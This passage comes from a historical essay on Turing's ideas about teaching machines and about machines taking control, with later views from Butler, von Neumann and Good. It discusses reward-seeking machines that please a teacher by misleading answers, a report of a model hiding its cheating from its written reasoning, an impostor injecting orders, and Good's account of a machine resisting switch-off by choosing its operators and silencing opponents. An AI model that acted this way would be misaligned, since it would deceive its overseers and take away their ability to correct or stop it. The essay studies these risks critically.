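3. From these two facts it concludes "Do your homework now", and classes this as well established too.
4. The machine starts its homework.

A logician might object that an order can't be true or false, so it can't follow from the claim that everything the teacher says is true. But Turing wrote that the machine's reasoning need not satisfy "the most exacting logicians". What matters is how the machine behaves. At this stage, it acts once it has accepted the order as established, and needs no desire to please the teacher or fear of punishment.

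This is a neat solution, but it depends on the second step. If the teacher gives a mistaken order, such as telling the machine to erase last week's results when he means last year's, the machine classes the order as well established and erases the wrong ones. It has no separate step for checking whether the order makes sense. The machine also stores the teacher's factual mistakes as established facts and can draw further conclusions from them.

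Contradictions are a worse problem, because in standard logic any statement follows from a contradiction. If a teacher said on Monday that the homework was due on Tuesday and later said that it was due on Wednesday, a machine that reasoned strictly could derive any imperative, including one that nobody had given. Turing's looser system might avoid this. He had a similar problem in mind when he discussed paradoxes about classes of things, and he suggested giving the machine cautionary imperatives, much like telling a child not to go too near the edge of a cliff. These would protect the machine only as long as nothing in the store overrode them.

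An impostor would instead attack the first step, where the machine has to tell whether the message comes from its teacher. In Turing's 1951 version, people communicate with the machine by keyboard, so anyone who sat down at it could pass for the teacher. An impostor who got "Teacher says 'Send me the results'" into the store would not need to persuade the machine of anything else. Turing didn't raise this problem, although he had just based the imitation game on the difficulty of telling who is typing.

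Changing the second step to "Most of what the teacher says is true" would help with mistakes, but an order would then be only probable. The machine would need another rule for how probable an order must be before it acts, and depending on how strict that rule was, it might ignore genuine orders or obey false ones. The designers could also limit the teacher's authority to certain subjects, such as homework. Either change gives the machine more to judge for itself, which makes its response to an order harder to predict.

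The machine could also produce imperatives of its own by generalising from experience, though some would come from an authority. Turing's examples concern methods of reasoning. Many steps are permissible at each stage of a logical argument, and choosing well among them makes the difference between "a brilliant and a footling reasoner". For example, the machine might have an imperative not to use a slow method when it has proved another to be quicker.

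In Turing's description, the machine carries out any well-established imperative in the same way as a harmless-sounding order not to use the slower method, whether the imperative came from the teacher or from the machine's own reasoning. He expected a machine without limbs to have only rather intellectual imperatives, such as doing homework. Nothing in the logic would therefore stop the machine from acting more widely if someone gave it arms and legs.

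Some readers found the idea of a learning machine paradoxical, because a machine's rules of operation should cover everything it will ever do. Turing agreed that the basic rules never change. Learning changes only more modest rules that hold for a time, and he suggested a parallel with the Constitution of the United States. In 1954, Wiener similarly distinguished constraints that designers fix from preferences that a machine can revise. Turing fixed only how the machine learns and reasons, whereas Wiener wanted to fix some limits on what it does.

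### Two keys and an index of experiences

In the 1951 talk "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory", Turing described a machine that makes more use of its past. It keeps a chronological list of every statement it has made or received and every move it has made in games. It also has "indexes of experiences". One index might list words alphabetically, with the times they had occurred, and another might list patterns of pieces on a go board.

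When the machine has to choose, it looks up features of the present situation in these indexes, finds what it did in similar situations and checks whether the outcome was good or bad. If the evidence is mixed, it might score each option by subtracting the number of bad outcomes from the number of good ones. Suppose it has met a certain go pattern seven times. Attacking turned out well three times and badly once, while defending turned out well once and badly twice. Attacking scores 2 and defending scores −1, so the machine attacks. Turing thought that crude rules like this would do for a start, and that an educated machine might eventually work out better ones.

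But the machine can't count votes without a way to distinguish good outcomes from bad ones. Turing wrote that without some idea of a favourable outcome, it was very hard to see how to proceed. He proposed giving the schoolmaster two keys, one representing pleasure and the other pain, so at this stage a good outcome is whatever the schoolmaster marks with the pleasure key.

The machine would come to treat conditions that had regularly accompanied pleasure as desirable, and those that had accompanied pain as undesirable, so it would not depend on the keys forever. For instance, it might learn to take certain signs of the schoolmaster's anger so seriously that he no longer needed to "apply the cane".

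This is a convenience, as Turing presented it, but it is also the clearest account in his work of how a machine could acquire aims that nobody deliberately gave it. If the schoolmaster always types "Well done" just before he presses the pleasure key, the machine may come to treat those words as desirable in themselves. If it later discovers that it gets them more often by choosing easy problems, it will do so, even though the schoolmaster wanted it to learn difficult ones. The schoolmaster may not notice everything that regularly happens when he presses a key, whereas Grey Walter, in his experiment of the same year, decided what the whistle would signal.

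### Satisfying a teacher who can't see inside

Near the end of the 1950 paper, Turing explained why a learning machine should include a random element. He described learning as a search for "a form of behaviour which will satisfy the teacher", or meet some other criterion. A systematic search may have to work through a large block of possibilities that contains no solution. A random search can avoid this, and it doesn't matter much if it tries the same possibility twice, as long as there are several solutions.

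Turing's own number puzzle is a bad illustration of the value of random search, because 81 is the only answer. A systematic search from 51 finds it on the 31st try, while random guesses among the 149 numbers between 50 and 200 take 149 tries on average. But Turing expected that a great many forms of behaviour would satisfy a teacher, which makes random search much more attractive.

The same abundance creates a difficulty that Turing didn't mention. If many forms of behaviour satisfy the teacher, the machine may settle on one that he would reject if he knew more about it. A teacher who checks only the answers to a set of sums will give the same reward to a pupil who works them out, one who copies from a friend and one who has found the answer book. His rewards therefore can't steer a machine towards working out the sums.

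A teacher may not be able to solve this by looking at how the machine reaches its answers. Turing warned that the teacher "will often be very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", even if he can predict the pupil's behaviour to some extent. He expected this to be most true late in the education of a machine that had developed from a child machine of a well-tried design. In ordinary computing, by contrast, the programmer tries to have a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment, and manages it only with a struggle. Turing used the teacher's ignorance as another argument against Lovelace, since a teacher who doesn't know what is happening inside the machine can hardly have ordered it in detail.

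Together, these two remarks imply that the lessons favour behaviour that looks right to the teacher, whether or not it is right. The search stops when he is satisfied, and he can judge only what he can observe.

Rewarding the pupil for showing its work doesn't necessarily help, because the pupil then has to make the work look right too. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, describes a small training run that put pressure on a model's written reasoning. The model mentioned cheating 61 per cent less often in its reasoning, but signs of cheating in its solutions rose by 26 per cent, and the share of cheating that went unmentioned rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

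Turing's machine pupils could deceive a teacher without planning to. A machine that tries things at random and keeps whatever is rewarded will keep a misleading answer as readily as an honest one if the teacher can't tell them apart. Turing accepted that a teacher could predict his pupil "to some extent", and that may be enough for most lessons. But the teacher's prediction is based on situations already seen, and Turing's own 1,000-unit program was an extreme example of how little can be learned from those about the next one.

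### When does teaching become cheating?

In the 1951 talk, Turing required that the teacher not know the machine's inner workings in detail, because otherwise someone could easily arrange the machine's experiences so that they automatically built its structure into a form planned in advance. Turing called this "a gross form of cheating" and thought it nearly as bad as hiding a person in the machine. The remark comes from this talk, as Gonçalves says, not from "Can Digital Computers Think?", the BBC lecture of the same year.

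If the teaching were rigged, Lovelace would still be right. The machine would appear to learn, but its maker would have known the result in advance and delivered it as a series of lessons instead of a program. Turing's 1948 experiment came close to this, because he had worked out the machine's internal situations before he planned how to organise it.

Turing admitted that he couldn't define honest education mathematically, so he suggested dividing the work between two people. A highly competent schoolmaster who was interested in the project would do all the teaching but would be forbidden any detailed knowledge of the machine's inner workings. The mechanic who had built the machine would keep it running but take no part in the teaching. If he suspected that it had been operating incorrectly, he could return it to an earlier state and ask the schoolmaster to repeat the lessons from there.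 This arrangement would separate control of the lessons from the knowledge needed to plant a result.

Turing wanted each machine to have a tape of random digits to help it make choices. He noted that an experimenter could fake some of the digits, and thought this could be useful in experiments as a way of controlling how the machine developed. Even a little faking could matter. If the experimenter fixed ten choices between two possibilities in the machine's favour, only about one in 1,024 machines without faked choices would develop as well by luck. Turing warned that this figure was rough, because nobody can measure a machine's degree of development exactly.

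Turing's rule that the teacher must not know how the machine worked inside was also meant for a demonstration. He said its only purpose was to test the mechanic's good faith, and that nobody would follow it while the work was still experimental. Someone who wanted to be sure that a machine would pursue a particular aim would try to arrange its experiences to produce that result, which Turing called cheating. He objected because he wanted to prove that a machine could learn, and a result the teacher had planted wouldn't prove that.

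Under his rules, though, nobody both understands the machine and judges what it is learning. If the machine discovers a way to please the schoolmaster that he never intended and hasn't noticed, he will keep pressing the pleasure key. The mechanic won't intervene either, because he may return the machine to an earlier state only if he suspects a fault, and the machine is working perfectly.

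## Did Turing expect machines to take control?

Turing ended his talk about the schoolmaster and the mechanic by supposing that people actually built such machines. He concluded that people would sooner or later have to expect the machines "to take control". Readers disagree about how seriously he meant this. He had been making similar remarks since 1947, often with a joke.

### Masters, servants and intellectuals

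Turing's earliest remarks on the question are in *Lecture to L.M.S. Feb. 20 1947* (Turing, 1947), a talk to the London Mathematical Society about the Automatic Computing Engine, which he was designing for the National Physical Laboratory. *Alan Turing*, a chronology from the University of Auckland, lists the talk as the first public lecture to mention computer intelligence.

Turing divided the people who would work with the computer into masters, who plan its instructions, and servants, who feed it punched cards, collect data and repair it. He expected the computer to take over both jobs. Mechanical limbs and sense organs would replace the servants. The masters would also be replaced, because once a technique becomes routine, someone can write instructions that let the computer carry it out. He suspected that the masters would resist by surrounding their work with mystery and "well chosen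 gibberish", and he called this resistance "a very real danger".

The danger here comes from people protecting their jobs, and the computer takes over only their work. Turing was also contradicting his laboratory's director, Sir Charles Darwin. Three months earlier, after newspapers had begun to write about "electronic brains", Darwin had assured readers of *The Times* that the new machines would increase the need for thought rather than replace it.

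In his 1948 report for the laboratory, Turing listed five reasons why people deny that machines could be intelligent. The first was an unwillingness to admit that mankind could have rivals in intellectual power, and he remarked that intellectuals "have more to lose" than others. He wrote that even people who accept the possibility agree that it would be very disagreeable, just as being superseded by another animal species would be. The second was a religious belief that building such machines is "Promethean irreverence", a reference to Prometheus, who stole fire from the gods in Greek myth.

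Turing called both objections purely emotional and thought they hardly needed refuting. But he conceded that, as far as they influence us, we are bound to feel "rather uneasy about the whole project", at least for the present. He added that we cannot ignore them completely, because the idea of intelligence is itself emotional rather than mathematical.

In 1950 Turing called the fear of rivals the "heads in the sand" objection. People who held it argued that "the consequences of machines thinking would be too dreadful," so we should hope and believe that they can't. Turing thought these people needed consolation more than refutation, and joked that they might find it in the transmigration of souls. The joke is a fair response to the claim that machines can't think, since something dreadful can still be possible, but it leaves open whether the consequences would be dreadful.

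### The two talks of 1951

Turing wrote both of his 1951 talks for BBC programmes. The archive dates "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory" only to about 1951, so it is unclear which talk came first. He gave it on *The '51 Society*, where a panel discussed each guest's talk. The regular panellists included Max Newman and Michael Polanyi, who had argued about minds and machines at the Manchester seminar in 1949.

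His argument there has five steps:

1. A fairly simple machine can learn from experience and become a much more capable one.
2. Such machines would not die.
3. They could talk to one another "to sharpen their wits".
4. So it would probably not take them long "to outstrip our feeble powers".
5. So at some stage they would take control.

Turing began the last part of his talk by asking listeners to assume, "for the sake of argument", that such machines were possible. He predicted great opposition from intellectuals afraid of losing their jobs, but thought their fear was probably mistaken, since they would have plenty to do trying to understand what the machines were saying.

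The fourth step is only partly justified. When a person who has studied for twenty years and worked for forty dies, much of their knowledge is lost, and the next person has to start again. A machine that never dies could go on learning for centuries. This is a good reason to expect machines to get ahead eventually, but not soon. People also learn by talking to one another, and Turing gave no estimate of how fast machines would learn that way. He had assumed in 1950 that teaching a child machine would take about as much work as teaching a child.

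"Can Digital Computers Think?" aired on the Third Programme, the BBC's most intellectual service, on 15 May 1951. According to Jones, a typical broadcast there had about 90,000 listeners. Other speakers in the series repeatedly assured the audience that their work was not leading to electronic brains. Turing noted that such talks usually offer "a grain of comfort" by naming some human characteristic that no machine could imitate, and said that he could offer none.

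If a machine can think, Turing said, it might think more intelligently than people do, "and then where should we be?" He compared this to the possibility that pigs or rats might supersede us, which people no longer worry about because they have lived with these animals for so long without seeing them get much cleverer. He thought the danger from machines was much closer. He called it "remote but not astronomically remote" and said that, if it came at all, it would almost certainly come within the next millennium.

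This statement begins with "if", so it does not forecast that machines will overtake people within a thousand years. It also allows a very long delay. In the same talk, Turing thought it probable that by the end of the century a machine's typed answers would be extremely difficult to tell from a man's. Machines could reach that standard in 2000, take another nine and a half centuries to surpass people, and still be within his limit. In the other talk, he expected the change to be quick once it had started. The two statements are compatible if the millennium is only an outer limit, but they give listeners very different impressions.

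Turing also mentioned a way of keeping machines subservient, "by turning off the power at strategic moments", but he did not claim that it would work. His point was that even if people could keep the machines under control, they would feel greatly humbled as a species.

### Why would cleverer machines be in charge?

The argument's weakest step is from intelligence to control, because the cleverest person in an organisation often doesn't run it. Turing, for example, worked at the National Physical Laboratory under its director, Charles Galton Darwin.

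Neither talk mentions machines wanting control, which is one way they might come to have it. Turing's learning machines would aim at whatever had regularly accompanied a reward, and he gave no reason to expect that to be power.

Turing imagined machines taking control "in the way that is mentioned in Samuel Butler's 'Erewhon'". Butler's machines become masters because people can't live without them and competition stops anyone from giving them up. Dependence alone doesn't give something power over people (they depend on air, too), but Turing's machines would also make decisions. If a country relies on a machine to plan its food supply, and nobody there still knows how to plan it, then in practice the country has to accept the machine's plan.

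In his 1947 lecture, Turing describes how people might lose this knowledge as one technique after another becomes routine and passes to the computer. Combined with Butler's ideas, the lecture suggests an argument that Turing never wrote out, in which machines gain control without having any goal beyond their assigned work. Organisations that let machines plan do better than those that don't, so the rest have to follow. People then stop learning to plan, and eventually they can't judge the machines' plans well enough to overrule them.

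The same argument makes the power switch less reassuring. People can turn off a machine at a strategic moment only if they recognise the moment and can manage without the machine while it is off. This is why the company in Murray Leinster's story refuses to shut down its central store.

Dependence on machines still doesn't make it inevitable that they will take control. A country could keep trained human planners, or compare the plans of several machines that different people had built. Butler would reply that these safeguards cost money and competitors would skip them. But a law can impose the same cost on every competitor within a country, and a treaty might do so between countries. Dependence makes a machine takeover plausible, but Turing made the stronger claim that we should "have to expect" one.

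Butler imagined that machines would treat people well because they would still need them for repairs and fuel. This, his main reassurance, is weaker in Turing's version, because the computer in the 1947 lecture eventually has mechanical limbs to do the servants' work and so would need people less.

### Was he joking?

In his 2004 edition of Turing's papers, Copeland wrote of the 1951 predictions, "No doubt this is comic-strip stuff". Gonçalves quotes this line as if Copeland were treating the remarks as childish comedy. But in his next sentence, which begins "Nevertheless", Copeland praises Turing's grasp of what a universal machine could do when the only computers were tiny. Copeland was calling the images hackneyed, and left open whether Turing believed them.

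Diane Proudfoot thinks that Turing was poking fun at people who feared machines. She calls his response "gentle mockery" with "a serious edge", and the serious part is the lesson in humility. *Alan Turing and evil Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 Oxford University Press blog article, takes a similar view and describes the alarm in newspapers of the period. They warned that "the controlled monster" would become "the monster in control", and found a pilot model of his computer nearly as frightening as the atom bomb.

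However, the article handles its evidence carelessly. It treats the mention of *Erewhon* as a signal that the remark about the pig and the rat is ironic, but Turing made the two remarks in different talks. It also reports that he called the prospect of machines superseding people "remote", but leaves out "but not astronomically remote". The article accepted his estimate that a machine would need at least 100 years to pass his test. Language models passed a three-player version in 2025, 73 years after he gave that estimate.

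Gonçalves argues that Turing's remarks are satire aimed at intellectuals who guard their own power. His evidence is good, because Turing kept returning to these people over several years and before quite different audiences. In 1947 he described masters who hide behind gibberish. In 1948 he said intellectuals have more to lose, in 1950 that they are especially likely to bury their heads in the sand, and in 1951 that they fear for their jobs.

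Gonçalves goes beyond this evidence when he suggests that Turing hoped intelligent machines would spread power more evenly. He relies partly on a remark that Newman remembered, in which Turing imagined proud owners repeating the funny things their machines had said that morning. This suggests that ordinary people would own the machines, but machines that took control would not be sharing power with their owners. Intellectuals were also not Turing's only target, since he said on the radio that people would feel humbled "as a species".

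Writers on the risks of AI usually take the prediction literally. Luke Muehlhauser's 2012 timeline, published as lukeprog, lists the talk under the idea of a potentially rapid transition from machine intelligence to machine takeover. His extract stops just before the reference to *Erewhon* and omits the words "for the sake of argument", which makes the forecast look more definite than it was. Information Age's *Alan Turing's nephew issues warning about artificial intelligence* prints the sentence about control beside the views of Turing's nephew, Sir John, who argues that pulling out the plug won't work because a machine that can communicate with other computers could spread itself around the world.

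These readings conflict less than they seem to, because a person can joke about something he believes. Turing's friend Denis Williams recalled that with him "jest and earnestness were often closely intermingled". The satire that Gonçalves describes even requires some sincerity, because teasing professors about losing their jobs to a machine only works if the machine might one day be able to do the work. Turing also admitted to some unease in a 1948 technical report, which was not written to entertain a radio audience.

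The reference to *Erewhon* is too weak as evidence of irony to support Proudfoot's side of the argument. Turing had listed the novel's three chapters on machines in the bibliography of his 1950 paper, among works by Gödel and other logicians. In June 1949, after Turing told *The Times* that machines might write sonnets, a Benedictine monk, Illtyd Trethowan, wrote to the newspaper urging responsible scientists to dissociate themselves from him. Trethowan warned that people might have to guard against hostile machines, as Butler's Erewhonians did. When Turing cited the novel two years later, he may have been both teasing critics like Trethowan and pointing to a real argument.

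Turing probably expected machines to overtake people eventually, and thought they might well take control too. He was less sure about control, which he mentioned in one conditional sentence that draws on a satirical novel. His remarks are not much of a warning, because although he said people would feel humbled, anxious and afraid for their jobs, he didn't say that machine control would be a disaster or suggest how to prevent it.

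### Von Neumann's threshold

Turing's argument assumes that machines can advance far beyond the level at which people first build them. The Hungarian-American mathematician John von Neumann was working on the related question of whether a machine can build another as complicated as itself. This seems impossible, because the builder needs a complete plan of the product as well as the equipment to carry it out.

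In a 1948 lecture, "The General and Logical Theory of Automata", von Neumann accepted that simple automata, or self-acting machines, can produce only less complicated ones. Lukeprog quotes him as saying that complication at these lower levels is "probably degenerative", but that above a minimum level automata can reproduce themselves or "even construct higher entities".

His design for a self-reproducing machine has these parts:

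- A constructor, which builds any automaton from a description, using a supply of components.
- A copier, which duplicates any description.
- A controller, which has the constructor build what the description specifies, has the copier duplicate the description, and puts the duplicate into the new machine.
- A stored description of the constructor, copier and controller.

The machine builds a second constructor, copier and controller and gives them a copy of the description, so the new machine can do the same. The original machine first follows the description as instructions, then copies it without interpreting it, so the description doesn't have to include a description of itself, which would in turn need another, without end. If someone adds the plan of an extra device to the description, the machine builds a successor that also has the device and is therefore more complicated than its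 parent.

In lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949, von Neumann said that below a critical size, each automaton produces something simpler. Above that size, he said, the process "if properly arranged, can become explosive", with each automaton producing others more complex and capable than itself.

An invented example shows why a threshold matters. Suppose an automaton with 100 parts builds another with 100, and any surplus or shortfall from 100 grows by a tenth in each generation. An automaton with 110 parts then builds one with 111, and after fifty generations its descendant has about 1,270. An automaton with 90 parts builds one with 89, and its line dies out in the twenty-fifth generation. Turing used the same sort of threshold in 1950, when he compared minds with atomic piles.

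Von Neumann was discussing construction, not intelligence. In the passages that lukeprog quotes, he did not predict that complex automata would outthink people or rule them, and he gave no dates. In his design, improvement requires a better description, which must come from a person or a lucky accident. A factory that can build anything from a plan still has no way to select the plans worth building. The timeline describes him as coming very close to the idea of an intelligence explosion, but his design lacked a machine that could write better descriptions.

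### Good's explosion

I. J. Good was a British statistician who had worked with Turing on German naval codes during the war. In "Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata" (1959), which lukeprog also quotes, Good wrote that once a machine is good enough, people can have it design an even better one. He predicted that an "explosion" would then "clearly occur", and that people would hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines and no longer need to work.

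This explains why machines might pull ahead quickly, which Turing's talk did not. But "clearly" is too strong. Suppose the first redesign improves a machine by 10 points on some scale, the next by 5, the next by 2.5, and so on, halving each time. The total improvement never exceeds 20 points, however many redesigns follow. An explosion requires machines to get better at finding improvements faster than improvements get harder to find, and the passage gives no evidence that they would.

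Good also gave a simpler explanation of how machines would come to be in charge: people would deliberately hand over their problems to them. He thought the result might be a Utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the situation. "The important thing will be to give them the aim of serving human beings," he wrote. In a few lines, Good connected two subjects that Turing had discussed separately, how a teacher might give a machine aims and how machines might take control. Turing never asked which aims a machine should have by the time it took control.

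He did not explain in that passage how to give a machine this aim, or what would count as serving people. Jack Williamson's humanoids, which ruined people's lives by protecting them, already had almost the same aim in 1947.

In 1970 Good considered the suggestion that people could simply switch off a very intelligent machine. He pointed out that the machine could recommend its own operators and see that they were well paid. It could choose older men who weren't worried about losing their jobs, and later replace them with robots. It could have its opponents ridiculed and, if necessary, imprisoned. Good concluded that people should watch the machine's motivation, as they should with politicians.
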